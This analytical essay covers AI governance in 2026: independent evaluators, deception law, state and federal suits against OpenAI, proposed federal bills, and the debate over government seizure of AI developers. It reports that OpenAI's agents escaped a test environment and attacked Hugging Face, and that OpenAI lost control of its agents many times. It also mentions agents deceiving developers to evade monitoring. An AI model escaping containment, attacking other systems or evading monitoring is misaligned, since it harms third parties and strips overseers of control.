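Outside assessment is a newer kind of private rule. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from these assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

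These assessors can learn far more than a regulator reading a published framework, but the company they assess chose them and agreed to what they would examine. A developer could make the arrangement binding by writing it into its framework, because it would then face penalties under SB 53 for shutting the assessors out, but it could also remove the promise in the next revision.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

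The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer advertises that it tests its models in a sealed environment, the law requires the advertisement to be true, although it doesn't require the developer to use a sealed environment. The developer makes the claim voluntarily but can face a penalty if it is false, and in many states the government does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

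The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order against the company, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it in 2011 of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

States can often seek penalties immediately. Florida is suing OpenAI for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled Floridians as one violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, a thousand times the most SB 53 allows for violating a framework. Courts count violations in different ways and rarely impose the maximum. Still, a developer can face a much larger penalty under an ordinary consumer protection law, written long before frontier AI, than under California's AI safety law.

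This method is limited because vague praise such as "we care about safety" is hard to prove false, and a broken promise is not necessarily a lie. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The states now cite an unfulfilled pledge on computing power as part of a façade of safety. They would have a good claim if OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge, or let people rely on it after abandoning it. Even then, OpenAI could reply that hardly anyone chose a chatbot because of how the company allocated its computing power. A claim that the product is suitable for 13-year-olds is a much better target, because parents act on it.

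Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer's lawyers may advise it to replace a specific safety commitment with a vaguer one. SB 53 limits that response by requiring large developers to address all ten subjects, though it cannot make their answers ambitious.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states have the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

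The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harming people. They allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

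The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some of the suits also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A county court in Iowa or Nebraska could grant that request and so set a rule for frontier research that no American legislature has passed, but this is unlikely because courts normally fit the remedy to the wrong. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents would more likely order the company to correct its claims, add warnings or change how the chatbot treats children.

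California's suit directly concerns how OpenAI develops its models. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states demanded in a letter that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could run them responsibly, but such a letter carries no penalty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in September and sued on November 16.

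The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

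The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute rather than SB 53, even though SB 53 seems to punish companies for breaking their own safety policies. An unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another law, so SB 53 may still play a part. But the older laws offer Bonta more. SB 53's only remedy for a broken framework is a civil penalty, while Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. A public nuisance claim can also succeed if OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangers the public, even if OpenAI had never made a promise about safety.

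SB 53, the state's main AI safety law, may not have required a report of the attack either, even though its drafters feared this kind of event. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could argue in good faith that a hack of another company's servers met neither test.

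Private groups are also trying to use the unfair competition law. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under it, asking for court-ordered changes (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs can use the California law only if they have lost money or property.

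The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. A demand for documents is binding because a court can enforce it, but it isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. The agency can investigate deception without the new authority that mandatory testing would need. Since *Slaughter*, however, the president can fire commissioners who pursue a case he dislikes.

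### What the social media verdicts suggest

Recent cases against social media companies show how much such suits can cost. In 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act, after the state argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they were not. A judge added $567 million in August. The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Platformer, calls the New Mexico case the template for the suits against OpenAI.

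Meta then agreed to a settlement with nearly every state, worth up to $18 billion, that requires stronger protections for children. The protections bind only Meta, but Levy reports that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has accepted a burdensome rule has a reason to want its rivals bound by it too. If OpenAI settled, it would probably also urge its competitors to adopt similar terms, and what its lawyers negotiated with a few attorneys general could become the starting point for a law.

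Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, the federal statute that overrode California's deepfake law for platforms. Under Section 230, a service may not be treated as the publisher of information that "another" content provider supplied, and anyone who helps create the information, even in part, counts as a provider of it. A user who posts a threat on Facebook wrote it, whereas OpenAI's model composes the attack plan that ChatGPT gives a user who asks for one. Because the model composes the sentences, it would be a weak defense for OpenAI to argue that the answer draws on the user's words and on text from the internet. Justice Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument in a case against Google that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content.

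The Los Angeles plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by blaming the apps' design instead of particular posts. A deception claim avoids it more simply, because the company made the misleading statement itself. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a man posted fake profiles of his former girlfriend, Cecilia Barnes, with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee promised her the company would remove them, but it did not. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo negligently failed to remove the profiles, but did not bar a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise.

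OpenAI's First Amendment defense has a similar gap. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, even if OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT's answers are speech, an argument Judge Conway was not prepared to accept in the Character.AI case. OpenAI's better defense is that its safety claims were accurate or too general to mislead anyone, and that many of the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app. Juries will have to weigh the evidence for this state by state, so OpenAI could win in Idaho and lose in Arizona over the same advertisement.

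### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal proposal would replace part of this system. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and carry out plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and submit to audits. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the audits and could write regulations, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*

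Under the draft, as under California's SB 53, a company writes its own plan and the law requires it to follow that plan. The draft adds a rulemaking agency and compulsory audits, which SB 53 lacks. It would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both concern how companies develop models. States could still enforce laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to every business, so the eight states' deception claims would survive. California's nuisance claim would be more doubtful because it uses a general law to challenge a company's testing. The American Civil Liberties Union objects that the power to regulate use comes too late if a model acquires discriminatory behavior during development.

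Two other bills would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Neither has become law, and both will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

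## Arguments about whether states or companies will prevail

People who expect companies to overtake governments often point out that the largest technology companies take in more money each year than many countries produce. These comparisons usually set a company's revenue against a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which makes companies look much bigger than they are.

### Comparing companies with countries

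A company's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers. GDP counts only value added, which is the value of what a business sells minus the value of what it buys from other businesses. Suppose customers pay Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays $60 of that to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays $30 to a chipmaker. The three companies report $190 in revenue but add only $100 to GDP, of which Anthropic's share is $40.

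Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If 70 percent of that went to outside suppliers, mostly for computing, Anthropic's value added was about $20 billion a year. The 70 percent is an assumption; at 50 percent, the figure would be $34 billion. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $19 billion a day, which is more than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

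In a 2017 article, the political scientists Milan Babic, Jan Fichtner and Eelke Heemskerk compared companies' revenue with governments' revenue rather than with GDP. They found that most of the 100 largest entities on their list were companies, and argued that scholars should study large companies as international powers in their own right. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman had already objected to earlier rankings by sales, because fewer companies make the list when they are measured by value added. Comparing revenues addresses part of that objection, but governments can raise theirs by changing the law, without having to persuade customers to pay as companies do.

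*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) suggests measuring AI companies' economic power by their revenue relative to GDP, which would bring back the original problem. Comparing valuations with GDP is even more misleading. Anthropic wants a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it goes public, as Porcaro (2026) notes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* That exceeds most countries' GDP, but a valuation reflects all the future profits investors expect, while GDP measures one year's production.

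These figures don't measure who can give orders. In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's newest models offline with only a letter, and one stayed offline for 18 days.

### Whether the government could take over a developer

The simplest argument that states will prevail is that they have armies and police. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The argument has three premises:

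1. A government starts with far more force than any company.
2. It can monitor what the company is doing.
3. Once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government can seize it or threaten to.

Forethought concludes that a private company is less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government. It also expects that if a private company reaches AGI first, the government will step in, probably in haste.

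The second premise is the weakest. Forethought itself describes a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that its developer could dominate the world unless others act in time. Officials would have to notice early, but in 2026 they depended on companies to warn them. The government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that its own agents were attacking that company, so until then it could not have warned officials.

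Force may also fail to secure what makes a developer valuable, because soldiers can guard a data center but can't make researchers do good work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) warns from experience at a frontier developer that these companies "are not steel foundries," even while assuming that a determined government can rewrite any law in its way.

The leading case on government seizure of companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do this without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Congress has authorized takeovers before, as in 1918,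 when it let President Woodrow Wilson take control of the telephone and telegraph companies. The government returned them the next year.

A president who wanted to act without a new statute would probably turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. The act once let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The act still lets a president put the government's orders ahead of other customers', require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.

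Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers two orders the government could issue. The government would have a plausible case for demanding Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, because the act lets a president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because it looks like a demand for a product Anthropic does not make. Neither order would give the government ownership of Anthropic. Rozenshtein also observed that a credible threat might be enough to make Anthropic comply, but the company refused the next day and Hegseth used the supply chain designation instead.

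The Defense Production Act's powers are also temporary, and most were due to lapse on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted an extension in a stopgap spending bill, along with other extensions that run to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. A separate House bill would extend the act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a committee approved it 41 to 0.

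If Congress did authorize a seizure, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would require just compensation. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only two Anthropic shares and might then pay far less than $1.4 trillion. Under Anthropic's planned structure, a trust will control one of them, which appoints most of the board, and a company called Founder LLC will own the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value.

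The discount may be smaller than it looks, because courts usually base compensation on what a willing buyer would pay, and many buyers would pay a great deal to control Anthropic. But if a court valued control at a tenth of the company, the government would owe $140 billion, about a week of federal spending. The need for Congress's approval is therefore a bigger obstacle than the price. The We the People Amendment would end companies' constitutional right to compensation, which would remove the price as an obstacle too.

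### Control without ownership

A government that can get what it wants from a private developer has little reason to buy or seize it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this control without ownership "soft nationalization" and expects it to come in stages. Officials would first demand information about models and computing power, then set conditions on training, release and customers, and later draw developers into classified work and direct some of their capacity. They would seriously consider full nationalization only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

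The article names four events that could speed up the process: a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It also warns that if Washington can cut off American models without warning, foreign customers have a reason to choose open Chinese ones.

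This argument describes 2026 well, but the article appeared after the Pentagon dispute and the June letter, so only later events can test it as a forecast. The term is also so broad that almost any regulation seems to confirm it. For example, the government approves every new airliner design, but people don't consider Boeing nationalized. The argument is more than a forecast of growing regulation only if it includes the later stages, such as officials deciding how a developer divides its computing power between customers. There is no public evidence that officials have done this.

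The government could also become a part owner of AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that one proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public fund. Truman seized the steel mills against their owners' wishes, whereas the Trump administration has taken its stakes in companies such as Intel by consent, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out. Consent matters in court because a company that agrees to a stake doesn't sue over it. The Pentagon has kept its own stakes, though Lawfare reports that it has never made clear which law allows them.

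### The case for leaving developers in private hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) defends private ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposes that companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. He argues that property law is more robust than a newly created institution would be, that wide ownership gives powerful people a reason to oppose seizure of the companies, and that the plan is feasible because it is close to present practice.

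Under one plan for private ownership of AGI, the host government would promise not to nationalize the company or tax it punitively, but it could still ban unsafe products and even halt the development of more advanced models. Governments would still make the binding rules, so private ownership is not evidence that companies have prevailed.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer globally than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares their inequality using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans have equal influence.

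The result depends on counting everyone in the world. Among Americans alone, Bostrom's imagined national project would score 0, and share ownership would remain very unequal. Shares may also give their owners less influence than he hopes. He would like voting rights to be widely distributed, but Founder LLC will outvote anyone who buys Anthropic's ordinary shares whenever the two disagree.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes government ownership and notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. Bostrom is less confident that such calls will fail. He thinks AGI companies may be easier political targets than weapons makers, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for job losses elsewhere.

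### Whether power is already moving to companies

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in a 2021 essay, *The Technopolar Moment*, that the largest technology companies had become a new kind of geopolitical actor. In Singh and Reuel's summary, these companies draw their power from running digital infrastructure, governing users through algorithms and dominating markets across borders.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, applies a similar argument to AI. Its evidence is that companies release powerful products with little oversight, that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, and that company lawyers have left government lawyers "hopelessly outgunned."

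The figure on models is good evidence that governments have lost technical leadership, but it does not show that they have lost authority. Governments regulate airliners and medicines without building most of them. The essay's historical example, the East India Company, supports the view that states will prevail. The company had an army and governed much of India, but Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown after the rebellion of 1857. The example is less reassuring about how soon states will act, since Parliament did so only after a war.

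A more cautious version of the argument is easier to defend. In a 2023 paper cited by Singh and Reuel, the scholar Susana Coroado warns that technology companies may capture political institutions or sometimes ignore them, but does not expect the companies to replace states.

### States and companies that strengthen each other

Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They sort it into four modes, each with an example:

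- A government strengthens companies, as the Trump administration did by loosening AI rules and promoting Stargate, a private data center project.
- A government constrains companies, as the European Union does through its digital laws.
- A company strengthens a government, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does by censoring its models' answers and supplying state services.
- A company weakens a government, as Meta did when Russia used its platforms to interfere in American elections.

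This is a useful correction, but the scheme can classify any event, so no event could show it to be wrong. The paper acknowledges that it has no way to measure changes in power. Some events also fit several categories. When the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, the federal government strengthened a company in order to weaken a state law. A federal stake in OpenAI would be just as mixed, because the government would gain influence over the company but lose money whenever a regulator fined OpenAI.

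### What each argument predicts about courts

Bremmer, Bostrom, and Singh and Reuel wrote before 2026. Forethought's work and *Silicon Sovereigns* appeared in January 2026, before the government's two clashes with Anthropic. Few of these writers discuss American courts at length, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Argument | Expected role of courts | What would count against it |
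|---|---|---|
| States have force (Forethought) | Judges do not stop a government that is determined to take control | The government obeys a court and returns a developer it seized in a crisis |
| Control comes by degrees (The Cairo Review) | Judges let security officials set conditions, and few cases concern ownership | Courts strike down the conditions, or developers ignore them without suffering for it |
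| Private ownership can last (Bostrom) | Judges protect owners from seizure but uphold safety rules | A court approves a cheap seizure of a developer's controlling shares |
| Power is moving to companies (Bremmer, *Silicon Sovereigns*) | Companies defeat most rules or ignore them | Companies obey costly orders and lose their lawsuits |
| States and companies strengthen each other (Singh and Reuel) | Governments join companies in some cases and oppose them in others | Governments and companies always oppose each other |

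The events of 2026 count most clearly against the view that companies can ignore governments. Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours, xAI failed to get an injunction in California or Minnesota, and AI super PACs lost the general election race on which they spent the most. The milder claim that companies shape the rules they live under still holds. California's SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, and companies don't need to win in court to have that power.

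Judge Lin's decision is some evidence against the argument from force, since the president lost to a company in court despite commanding an army. Forethought could reply that the stakes were too low for the government to consider defying a judge. That is a fair reply, but it means only a crisis can properly test the argument.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon in September modestly supports the forecast in The Cairo Review's article, which was published before the ruling. A reversal by the full court would count against the forecast only slightly, because officials could still privately ask a developer to delay a model, and if the developer agreed, a judge would have nothing to review.
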